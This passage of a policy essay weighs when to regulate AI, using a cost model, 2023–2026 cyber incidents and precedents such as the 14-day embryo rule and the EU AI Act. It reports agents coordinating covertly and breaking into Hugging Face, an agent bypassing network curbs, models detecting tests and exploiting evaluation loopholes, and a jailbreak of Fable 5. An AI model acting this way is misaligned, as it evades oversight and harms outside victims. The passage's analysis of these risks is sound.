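Building capacity costs 0.10 now and 0.01 a year until year *t*. Assume this capacity also slows entrenchment, perhaps because officials notice risky dependence early and persuade companies to keep alternatives open, so that the cost of control grows only at the discount rate *r*. Discounting then cancels the growth, and the present value of the later cost is *p*. The total is 0.10 + 0.01·(1 − e^(−*rt*))/*r* + *p*.

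With *p* = 0.2, *g* = 10 per cent and *r* = 3 per cent, the costs are:

| Years until people know | Wait | Build capacity | Strict rules now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 30 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 1 |

After thirty years, control costs about 20 times what it costs today. Discounting reduces that to about 8 times, and the one-in-five chance of having to pay it reduces the expected cost to 1.63 times. Capacity is cheaper than waiting at horizons longer than about 9 years, and strict rules are cheaper than waiting at horizons longer than about 23. Capacity is cheaper than strict rules at every horizon, because the whole cost of strict rules is wasted in the four out of five cases where control isn't needed.

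With these numbers, a longer timeline is a reason to act earlier, because the technology has more time to become entrenched and harder to control. But *t* is the year when people learn whether they need control, which may be long before the danger arrives. If the danger is thirty years away but the evidence arrives in year 5, the loss is 0.28 from waiting and 0.35 from building capacity, so waiting is better. People who want to wait because AI is far off are therefore also assuming that the evidence will arrive early.

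### Changing the assumptions

The result depends most on *g*. If entrenchment raises the cost of control by only 1 per cent a year, waiting costs 0.19 if people learn the answer in ten years, 0.16 if they learn it in thirty and 0.11 if they learn it in sixty. Waiting is better at all three horizons, and a longer timeline makes it more attractive because discounting reduces the cost faster than entrenchment raises it. For capacity to be better than waiting, *g* has to be above about 9.6 per cent at ten years, 6 per cent at thirty and 4.8 per cent at sixty. So a longer timeline makes early action easier to justify only if *g* is higher than *r*.

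Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found a similar reversal. Irreversibility usually favours smaller policies than a short-sighted planner would choose, but if a policy's benefits rise over time, the best policy is at least as large as that planner's.

Nobody knows *g* for AI, and this uncertainty favours building capacity when the timeline is long. Suppose that *g* is equally likely to be 1 or 10 per cent, and that capacity makes no difference to entrenchment in the slow case. Building capacity then has a lower expected cost than waiting once the timeline exceeds about 17 years. At thirty years, the expected cost is 0.45 with capacity and 0.87 with waiting. Over those thirty years, a government that builds capacity wastes about 0.30 if entrenchment is slow, but one that waits incurs over 1.1 more in costs if entrenchment is fast.

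The discount rate matters too. At 1 per cent instead of 3, strict rules beat waiting after about 18 years instead of 23.

Another assumption is that society would pay any price for control. In practice, nobody would pay 20 to prevent a harm of 6. People would accept the harm instead, so waiting can never cost more than the harm itself, discounted and multiplied by *p*. If the harm in year 30 would be about 6 times today's cost of control, waiting and capacity cost almost the same. Strict rules beat waiting only if the harm would be more than about 12 times that cost. A permanent loss of human control would be far above that threshold. An economy that needs little human labour, the other danger that people call distant, might not be, since governments could soften its effects with taxes and benefits after it arrived.

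Evidence and disaster might also arrive together, when control is no longer possible. In that case, the table understates both the harm of waiting and the value of strict rules.

The assumption most favourable to building capacity is that it slows entrenchment. If it doesn't, capacity costs 1.93 at thirty years, compared with 1.63 for waiting, because the government pays for the agency and still pays as much for control as it would have without one. But capacity doesn't have to work nearly as well as the example assumes. At thirty years, it costs less than waiting if it reduces the growth in the cost of control from 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent, and less than strict rules if it reduces that growth to about 7.2 per cent.

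This accounts for much of the disagreement between people who want capacity first and people who want binding rules long before the danger. Testers and incident reports may do little to stop hospitals and armies from coming to depend on systems that nobody can safely switch off. Someone who believes this and also expects fast entrenchment should prefer strict rules when the timeline is long. They should also prefer strict rules if control is very likely to prove necessary, which at thirty years means a *p* above about 0.7.

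Capacity also has to leave the government able to act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a comparable point about businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. A business can wait, commit fully, or pay a limited amount for a pilot that teaches it how to use the technology. The pilot is valuable only because it changes what the business can do when it decides later. Citing earlier work, the paper also warns that such a choice counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision to make later. A testing agency that can't stop a release gives a government knowledge but not the right to act.

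### Lead time and the arrival date

Even if capacity does nothing to slow entrenchment, a government can still justify building it early because it takes time to build. Suppose it needs ten years to set up an agency and pass the necessary laws. If it waits until year 30 to start, it can't impose control until year 40, and entrenchment continues in the meantime. In today's terms, the cost of waiting rises from 1.63 to 3.29. Building capacity in advance would cost 0.30 and avoid the delay.

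But if the government knows the danger will arrive in year 30, it can start in year 20. The capacity then costs about 0.10 instead of 0.30 and is just as ready when the danger arrives. In Russell's asteroid example, work needs to start early because nobody can tell how long it will take to find a way to deflect the asteroid. If engineers knew the work would take ten years, they could reasonably begin in 2059.

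A range of dates is enough to decide when to start preparing. If someone is sure the danger will come between 20 and 40 years from now, a measure that takes ten years to prepare should start within ten years, and only measures that take about twenty years or more have to start now. Few measures take that long. Britain's AI Safety Institute took about a year to set up, but a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons can take more than twenty, and Bengio's proposed controls on chips would also be slow to take effect. On lead time alone, a government that expects danger in about 2050 should start work on treaties and chip controls now, and can recruit most of its testers later.

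If capacity does slow entrenchment, the danger's arrival date affects when to start much less than one might expect. In the worked example, delaying the agency by one year saves about 0.013, because the government pays the setup cost later and skips a year's running costs. But the delay also lets entrenchment raise the expected bill by 0.014, so starting now is slightly better than starting next year. This comparison is the same whether the danger is thirty or sixty years away, as long as it is far enough off for the agency to be worth building at all. If *p* were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the government should wait about six years before starting.

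A long timeline is a reason to act early if the cost of controlling AI is rising faster than the discount rate, acting now would slow that rise, and the danger is bad enough that people would pay much more to control it later. If early action wouldn't slow entrenchment, only measures that take decades to prepare need to start now, unless the cost is rising so fast that strict rules are worth imposing before anyone knows whether they are necessary. A long timeline is a reason to wait if the cost is rising slowly or if good evidence will arrive long before the danger does.

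## Whether evidence arrives before AI becomes hard to change

Nobody knows yet how early evidence of a danger decades away will arrive, or how hard AI will be to change by then. But between 2023 and 2026, one AI risk, cyberattacks, went from forecast to real incidents, and companies and the US government stopped or delayed several models. These events give some idea of how fast people learn about AI's dangers and how fast AI becomes entrenched.

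### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The problem Bengio and colleagues describe resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but their reason for not waiting is different. Collingridge thought waiting was a problem because the technology becomes hard to change. Bengio and colleagues worry about the harm people suffer while officials wait, and the only thing they expect to become entrenched is a bad policy. Their concern is a good reason to act quickly on a present danger like cyberattacks, but a poor reason to rush regulation of a distant one, because a system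 that hasn't been built isn't harming anyone yet.

The strength of the evidence varies by risk. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for AI-generated media and for weaknesses in software, but for risks that depend on future abilities, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Even good evidence goes out of date quickly. Using research published before December 2025, the team found no report of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. They published in February 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

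### How cyberattack went from forecast to incident

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England issued a declaration that named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as particular risks of frontier AI. All of these were mostly forecasts then, so cyberattack is a reasonable comparison for loss of control. That month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines on building secure AI systems, and it later published an assessment of the cyber threat. The NCSC expected AI to help defenders too, for example by identifying malicious emails.

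In 2025 the NCSC made a more exact forecast, that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses, so systems without the latest security fixes would face more attacks.

By then researchers could measure some of the relevant skills. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organisers had planted. One system found 77 per cent of them by itself, plus some that nobody had planted. In 2025 an AI system finished in the top 3 per cent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional one. That November an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models for 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions.

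Criminals' use of AI grew after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. The attackers connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools, and the models planned steps, examined the results and tried again. Some of the attacks caused downtime or gave the attackers a foothold for later. The NCSC stressed that the weaknesses were old ones that ordinary attackers could already have exploited, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

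On 26 November, an attack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online benefit and pension services offline. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee four days later that the attack was AI-enabled. Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI had been used. The government didn't name a suspect or say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, so the incident is weaker evidence than the headlines implied.

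Cyberattack therefore went from a risk named in an international declaration to a cause of national-scale harm in about three years, and the warnings were good. The NCSC's 2025 forecast correctly predicted the kind of attack and, if anything, put it slightly too late. The DARPA result and the intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work also came months before the autumn attacks.

Britain still wasn't ready. Martin notes that in January 2026 the government admitted it could not meet its target of protecting all public bodies from known weaknesses by 2030. Officials had repeatedly delayed a separate plan for the wider economy and were now aiming for 9 December. At the time of the attack, ministers were still planning to pass a cyber security bill. The government did have a plan for taking services offline, and benefit payments continued. But Britain mainly lacked the people and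 money to fix old systems, and better evidence about AI would not have supplied them. This supports Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity more than it supports strict rules on developers.

### Whether loss of control would give similar warning

Cyberattacks were easy to learn about. Researchers could plant flaws in software and count how many a model found, without hurting anyone. The first attackers had modest skills and tools, their victims usually noticed, and one attack rarely stopped people from defending against the next.

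Loss of control differs on the last point because the first full example would come too late to serve as a warning. People would have to learn from smaller failures that they managed to contain.

The Hugging Face break-in was one of these. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI contained them, and much of the industry took notice. Someone who expects advanced AI to be far off could reasonably say that this is how warnings are supposed to work.

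But the warning could have come earlier. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the break-in. If so, the company had evidence of a serious failure but didn't notice it until there was an outside victim. A comparable failure with no outside victim might go unnoticed for much longer.

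Tests may also become less informative as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1 per cent. If dangerous models can often recognise the test, so that it catches only 30 per cent of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent. A clean testing record may therefore be weaker evidence about loss of control than it was about hacking, because a model gains nothing by hiding its ability to find planted flaws unless it is already acting against its makers' wishes.

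The time for noticing problems may shrink as well. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* quotes a letter to Burnham in which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. A waiting period helps only if somebody uses it to look for problems. According to thezvi, OpenAI's agents had their message board for more than 14 days, and probably more than 60, without anybody noticing.

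The other distant danger, an economy that needs little human labour, should be much easier to see coming. Governments already publish employment and wage figures, and people would lose jobs in some occupations before others. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The International Labour Organisation estimates that 3.3 per cent of the world's jobs are in the category most exposed to AI, according to a Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times. Waiting for evidence is a far better policy for this danger than for loss of control, if governments can still act on the evidence when it comes.

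### Published weights and data centres

If AI got no closer to escaping human control for the next twenty years, some kinds of entrenchment would mostly stop, so waiting would do little to worsen them. This is largely true of entrenchment through published model weights and data centres. But firms' dependence on AI and the industry's political influence would probably keep growing, because they come from people using and profiting from the AI that already exists.

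Publishing a model's weights is the most permanent step a developer can take. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the weights afterwards, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace. Models with published weights are not far behind the best ones. Artificial Analysis, which scores AI models on a common index, gave Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in September 2026, a score of 58. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its own open model scored 46.

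For cyberattack, this loss of control over the weights already matters. For the distant dangers, it matters only once somebody publishes a capable enough model, and Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that current systems were not capable enough. Spreading more copies of a model that can't escape human control doesn't make an escape more likely. But people can make a published model more capable by adding better tools around it, and outside testers who did this found greater hacking ability in some models than tests before release had shown. A government therefore can't be sure on the day of release how dangerous a model will become, but a long period of publishing weak models still does much less harm than one mistake with a strong one.

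Data centres look more like the large, expensive power stations that worried Collingridge. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending 77 per cent above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

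Data centers are more flexible than power stations in some ways. The same chips can run almost any kind of AI, so a rule against training a particular dangerous system would leave the building useful for other work. Chips also go out of date within a few years, which gives owners regular chances to change their plans. A rule that sharply reduced the total amount of computation would waste far more money, so owners would resist it more strongly.

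The spending also depends on expectations, because investors are paying partly for models that don't exist yet. If AI stopped improving, they would probably build less. But the data centres already built would still need customers, so their owners would have good reason to sell computing cheaply. That would repeat Collingridge's hedging circle, and the lasting effect of today's building boom would be more firms that depend on AI.

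### Users, firms and political influence

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or roughly one in seven people. In July, 22 per cent of American firms were using AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

The 1.2 billion figure is mainly a measure of habit. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as a user, but she could switch to another chatbot or a cookbook the same afternoon, and a law requiring a safer design would hardly inconvenience her. Users would still object if politicians tried to take ChatGPT away. The 22 per cent figure is closer to what Collingridge meant by entrenchment, because a firm that has dismissed its translators, rewritten its software and trained its staff around one system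 would find the same law expensive. However, that figure also includes firms that use AI for very little.

McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. A company whose profits AI has not affected could probably still do without it.

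If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would pass 50 per cent in early 2031. This growth would not require new AI abilities. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor think, AI would keep becoming more entrenched for years after researchers stopped making discoveries.

As a rough calculation, suppose the cost of changing AI rises in proportion to the number of firms using it. The cost could then grow to at most about 4.5 times its present level, if use spreads from 22 per cent of firms to all of them. Over thirty years, that is about 5 per cent a year, just below the 6 per cent at which building capacity became cheaper than waiting in the worked example. If the average firm also came to depend on AI twice as heavily, the rate would be about 7 per cent, and building capacity would be cheaper. So for a thirty-year wait, the number of firms using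 AI matters less than whether they could still work without it. Adoption surveys don't measure this, but governments could ask firms what they would do if their AI system were unavailable for a month.

AI companies' political influence can also grow while the technology stays the same, because it comes from money and from the number of people with a stake. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November, so pension funds and small investors can now lose money when a government restricts its models.

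The columnist published in The Irish Times fears that AI will concentrate economic power, and so political power, in very few hands. This is a problem for the plan of waiting for job statistics, because by the time they clearly showed AI replacing workers, those workers might have lost much of their bargaining power. European specialists also worry about concentration. In the 2024 survey in *Governing rapid technological change*, they ranked AI's physical infrastructure and the concentration of power in a few companies as the top two emerging issues in governing AI. Only 22 people answered that round, and two of them worked in industry.

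Some political resistance to AI rules would weaken if progress stalled. Officials who refuse to slow down usually cite competition with China, and there would be less to compete over if neither country expected much better systems. Opposition to the companies can grow too. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, though far more people had just bought the shares.

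### What companies and governments stopped in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two best models off the market in an evening, which suggests that AI was not yet badly entrenched.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5.21 pm. The order applied only to foreign nationals, although news reports said that the government had frozen the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

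The government acted because of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

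On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

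So the government could stop a model quickly, using powers it already had, and it could reverse the decision within three weeks. Collingridge would have liked the speed of the correction but been less happy with the secrecy, since the original letter gave no details of the problem, and people can't easily find a mistake in a decision when they don't know the reasons for it. The method also works only on models that a company runs on its own computers. The government could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already public.

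The episode is weaker evidence about political influence, because a government may find it easier to restrict a company it is quarrelling with than the whole industry. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. The request to OpenAI, which was not in such a dispute, suggests that the quarrel was not the only reason for the restrictions.

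Companies also stopped work themselves. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September an agent got past network restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused further training and other work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

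These pauses followed incidents or bad test results. On 30 November Anthropic delayed a model although, by Amodei's account, it had had neither. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and reassigned more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors don't always punish a delay. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with safety.

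Competition limits how long such delays can last. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A company that paused alone for a year would lose its place, and Amodei calls a complete pause in AI development unrealistic and undesirable.

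All of these stops affected new or unreleased models. Fable 5's customers had used it for three days and could return to Anthropic's older models. This is encouraging about loss of control, which would most likely begin with the newest systems, before many firms depended on them. But it is weak evidence about how governments would handle a flaw discovered after a design had been in use for years. A government that found one in 2046 might have to withdraw a system that thousands of firms had built their work around, which no government has tried with AI.

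## What happened when governments wrote rules early, or waited

Governments have often had to decide whether to regulate a technology that was still taking shape, though nobody has yet had to withdraw an AI design that thousands of firms depend on. In four of the five cases below, legislators wrote rules early: Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, an American law on digital recording, the EU's AI Act, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. In the fifth, the US Congress deliberately waited, barring officials from writing most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft.

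These five cases show how rules go out of date and what it takes to correct them, but not how often either happens, because they are not a representative sample. Writers on regulation cite most of them because something went noticeably right or wrong, and few people write about an early rule that worked without attracting attention.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

After the first IVF baby was born in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should let scientists do with embryos outside the body. The committee recommended a 14-day limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers must stop growing an embryo at that limit, or earlier if the primitive streak appears. This groove marks the point where the embryo starts to form the layers of a body. Breaking the rule carries a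 maximum penalty of ten years in prison, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body.

When Warnock's committee reported, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for anything close to 14 days. *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows, calls the idea "purely imaginary" for the committee. Parliament banned something that no scientist could yet do, so this is the closest of the five cases to banning uncontrollable AI decades before anyone could build it. Warnock wanted a line that inspectors could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

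For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because their embryos died before reaching it. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote in 2026 that researchers now destroy embryos at day 14 because of the law, not technical limits. Its reviewers found no published study that had gone past day 14, even in countries that might allow it, so nobody knows how much further human embryos would develop. Other scientists have grown monkey embryos to about 27 days.

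Devaney (2025), who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group on the 14-day rule, calls it remarkable for standing the test of time for well over three decades (*Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). But for most of that time nobody was able to break the rule. The test began in 2016, and pressure to change the rule has grown steadily since. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day guidance (Genetic Literacy Project, *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed*, 2021). The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, then asked the government to extend the legal limit to 28 days, a recommendation it announced in 2024 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Its chief executive argued that research beyond day 14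 could provide valuable information. In 2026 the limit was still 14 days, and the Nuffield Council was preparing a final report for that autumn.

Other parts of the same Act were much easier to correct. In 2001 ministers used regulations, without a new Act, to add to the list of purposes for which scientists may study embryos. The Act's definition of an embryo caused more trouble because it relied on fertilisation, which the cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep doesn't involve. When a High Court judge ruled in November 2001 that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act, Parliament passed a law against reproductive cloning within about three weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling. Legislatures can evidently act very quickly when almost everyone agrees on the correction.

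The newest gap is that the Act doesn't cover embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells. The Nuffield Council doesn't want Parliament to treat these models as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted such research in Australia. It instead recommends three amendments, including a ban on implanting the models in a person or an animal.

### Digital recording and the personal computer

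Winter and Bullock use the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as their example of a law that the computer made obsolete. By the late 1980s Japanese companies were selling digital audio tape recorders, which could copy a CD without loss of quality. Record companies feared that people would stop buying music, and music publishers sued Sony. Congress then enacted a compromise between the industries. It required every digital recorder sold to consumers to contain a circuit that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of copies. Manufacturers had to pay a small royalty on recorders and blank media, and the Act barred lawsuits against consumers for copying music privately.

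Digital tape never became popular with ordinary buyers. By the end of the decade people were copying CDs onto their computers instead, and the Act did not apply to computers because it covered only devices made or marketed mainly for copying music. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act also did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because the Rio copied files from a computer's hard drive and not from a music recording.

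The loophole was only partly a failure of foresight, though it is usually described as one. Computers were common in 1992, and their makers did not want to pay royalties or install circuits that limited copying. The judges in the Rio case remarked that Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose. Legislators did not foresee how many people would use it. If they had waited until 1999 to write the Act, they would have known much more about copying but faced a richer computer industry that still wanted an exemption.

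Congress never rewrote the 1992 Act. It passed a different copyright law for the internet in 1998, and record companies sued file-sharing services and later individual users. Shops went on selling blank "music" discs that carried the royalty beside nearly identical data discs that didn't. In 2014 a group that collects the royalties sued carmakers whose dashboards could store CDs on a hard drive, arguing that the Act's definition of a recording device covered these systems. It lost in 2020, 28 years after the Act passed.

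Because the law was narrow, it did little damage after it went out of date, so nobody fixed it. Legislators have other things to do, and the few people who still receive royalties have a reason to defend it.

### Space passengers and the learning period

In 2004, the year of the first privately built crewed spaceflight, Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. Congress wanted companies to learn by flying. In the meantime, passengers would sign a form acknowledging that the government had not certified the craft. The FAA could still make rules to protect people on the ground, and it could regulate a particular design or practice after a serious injury or a very close call.

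Congress has extended this "learning period" seven times. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) traces the end date from 2012 to 2015, then to 2023, through several short extensions to January 2025, and then to 1 January 2028. In June 2026, the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page still gave the 2028 date. The latest extension was in a defence bill and one of the short ones was in a stopgap spending bill, so most members who voted for them were probably focused on other provisions.

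Waiting has worked tolerably well for safety so far. By May 2025, American companies had flown 51 commercial missions with people aboard, and no passenger had died. One crew member died in 2014 when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight. That accident met the condition for writing a rule, but the FAA wrote none, and the accident investigators did not recommend one.

The record is too short to prove much. About 15 of the 51 missions went into orbit, and nobody died on those. Even if one orbital flight in twenty were fatal, there would be a 46 per cent chance of 15 in a row without a death. But flights have become more frequent. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted one commercial operation with people aboard in 2020 and 12 in 2023.

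The companies were also supposed to use the learning period to agree on voluntary safety standards. The FAA told Congress in 2023 that standards were less advanced than expected, and suggested that the lack of regulation might be one reason, since companies had no requirement to write standards for. The RAND Corporation, in an independent assessment for Congress, did not find that the bar had helped standards develop. Companies were reluctant to share accident data with rivals. Both the FAA and RAND recommended letting the bar expire.

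The companies disagreed. A SpaceX executive told the Senate that early rules might freeze the industry at an early stage and slow down technologies that would make it safer. The industry's advisory committee said regulation should wait until flights were routine, which it thought could take decades. In April 2025 a committee that the FAA had set up to advise on new rules concluded that existing arrangements suited an industry in an "early development phase", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The FAA had published a list of indicators in 2017 to help define when the industry would be ready for regulation, but RAND pointed out that it had set no target for any of them.

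Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* defends the bar by comparing it with the early, unregulated years of commercial flying. That period lasted 12 years, from the first scheduled airline in the United States in 1914 until Congress regulated aviation in 1926. The spaceflight bar has already lasted 22 years. The FAA expected to publish a final rule about three and a half years after receiving its committee's advice. If it could not start drafting until January 2028 and took as long, its first rules would come out in mid-2031.

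The delay has not been a disaster, because the passengers are few and have agreed to the risk, and a spacecraft that proves dangerous can stay on the ground. By contrast, a loss of control over an AI system could harm people who never chose to use it. But the case does show that a plan to wait and then decide can lead to repeated postponement. An expiry date forced Congress to revisit the question repeatedly, and each time Congress put off the decision.

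### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by use, with bans on a few practices, strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and light rules for most others. It contained no duties aimed at general-purpose models, which are not built for any one use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, with heavier duties for any trained with more than 10^25 operations, and adopted the Act in 2024.

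The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act assumed that regulating uses of AI would be enough. That assumption became obsolete, and correcting it before the Act passed took legislators a few months of hard bargaining. They were lucky that the process was slow, because they would have needed a second law if they had finished a year earlier.

The drafters made other parts of the Act adjustable. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by itself. It can also decide that a model below the figure is risky enough for the heavier duties, or add to the list of high-risk uses. In 2025, independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains model developers' duties and is much easier to revise than the Act. Leicht treats the code as one more sign that the drafters kept failing to keep up with changes in AI. It could just as well be a sign of good drafting, since the details likely to change were in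 a document that officials could revise.

The deadlines caused the most difficulty because legislators had written them into the Act. The first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the first high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for other systems by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

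Eight months is fast for European legislation, but the argument was bitter. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write in The Regulatory Review that the Trump administration had pressed the EU to loosen its rules, especially for large American companies, and that groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared losing hard-won protections. Opening the Act to change a date let everyone ask for other changes. Some of these made the Act stricter, including new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

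The AI Act is a partial counterexample to Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's point that rules tend to persist, because legislators revised it before most of it applied. A rule may be harder to change once companies have paid to comply and inspectors have built their careers on it. Postponing a duty that a powerful industry dislikes is also easier than adding one.

The delay had little to do with the difficulty of predicting technology. The European specialists surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* broadly agreed that whether AI law stays useful will depend more on how it is implemented and enforced than on its technical details or scope. The missing standards fit that view, as does the advice to build regulatory capacity first. The postponed duties mostly concern present harms, such as unfair job rejections. The chapter on general-purpose models, which matters more for loss of control,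 has applied since August 2025.

China corrected its early rules faster. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes rules on synthetic media that the Chinese internet regulator released on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. New rules on generative AI were in force by 15 August 2023. Neuillé calls the first set obsolete, though its main requirement, that companies label synthetic content, suits ChatGPT's successors quite well. The regulator could move quickly because it writes such rules itself. Many people who want AI regulated would worry about giving a European or American agency that freedom.

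### Whether SB 1047 would have aged badly

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and report incidents. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

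Leicht claims that the bill would already have struggled to identify the most capable models by mid-2025. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so nobody can check this exactly, but there is some evidence.

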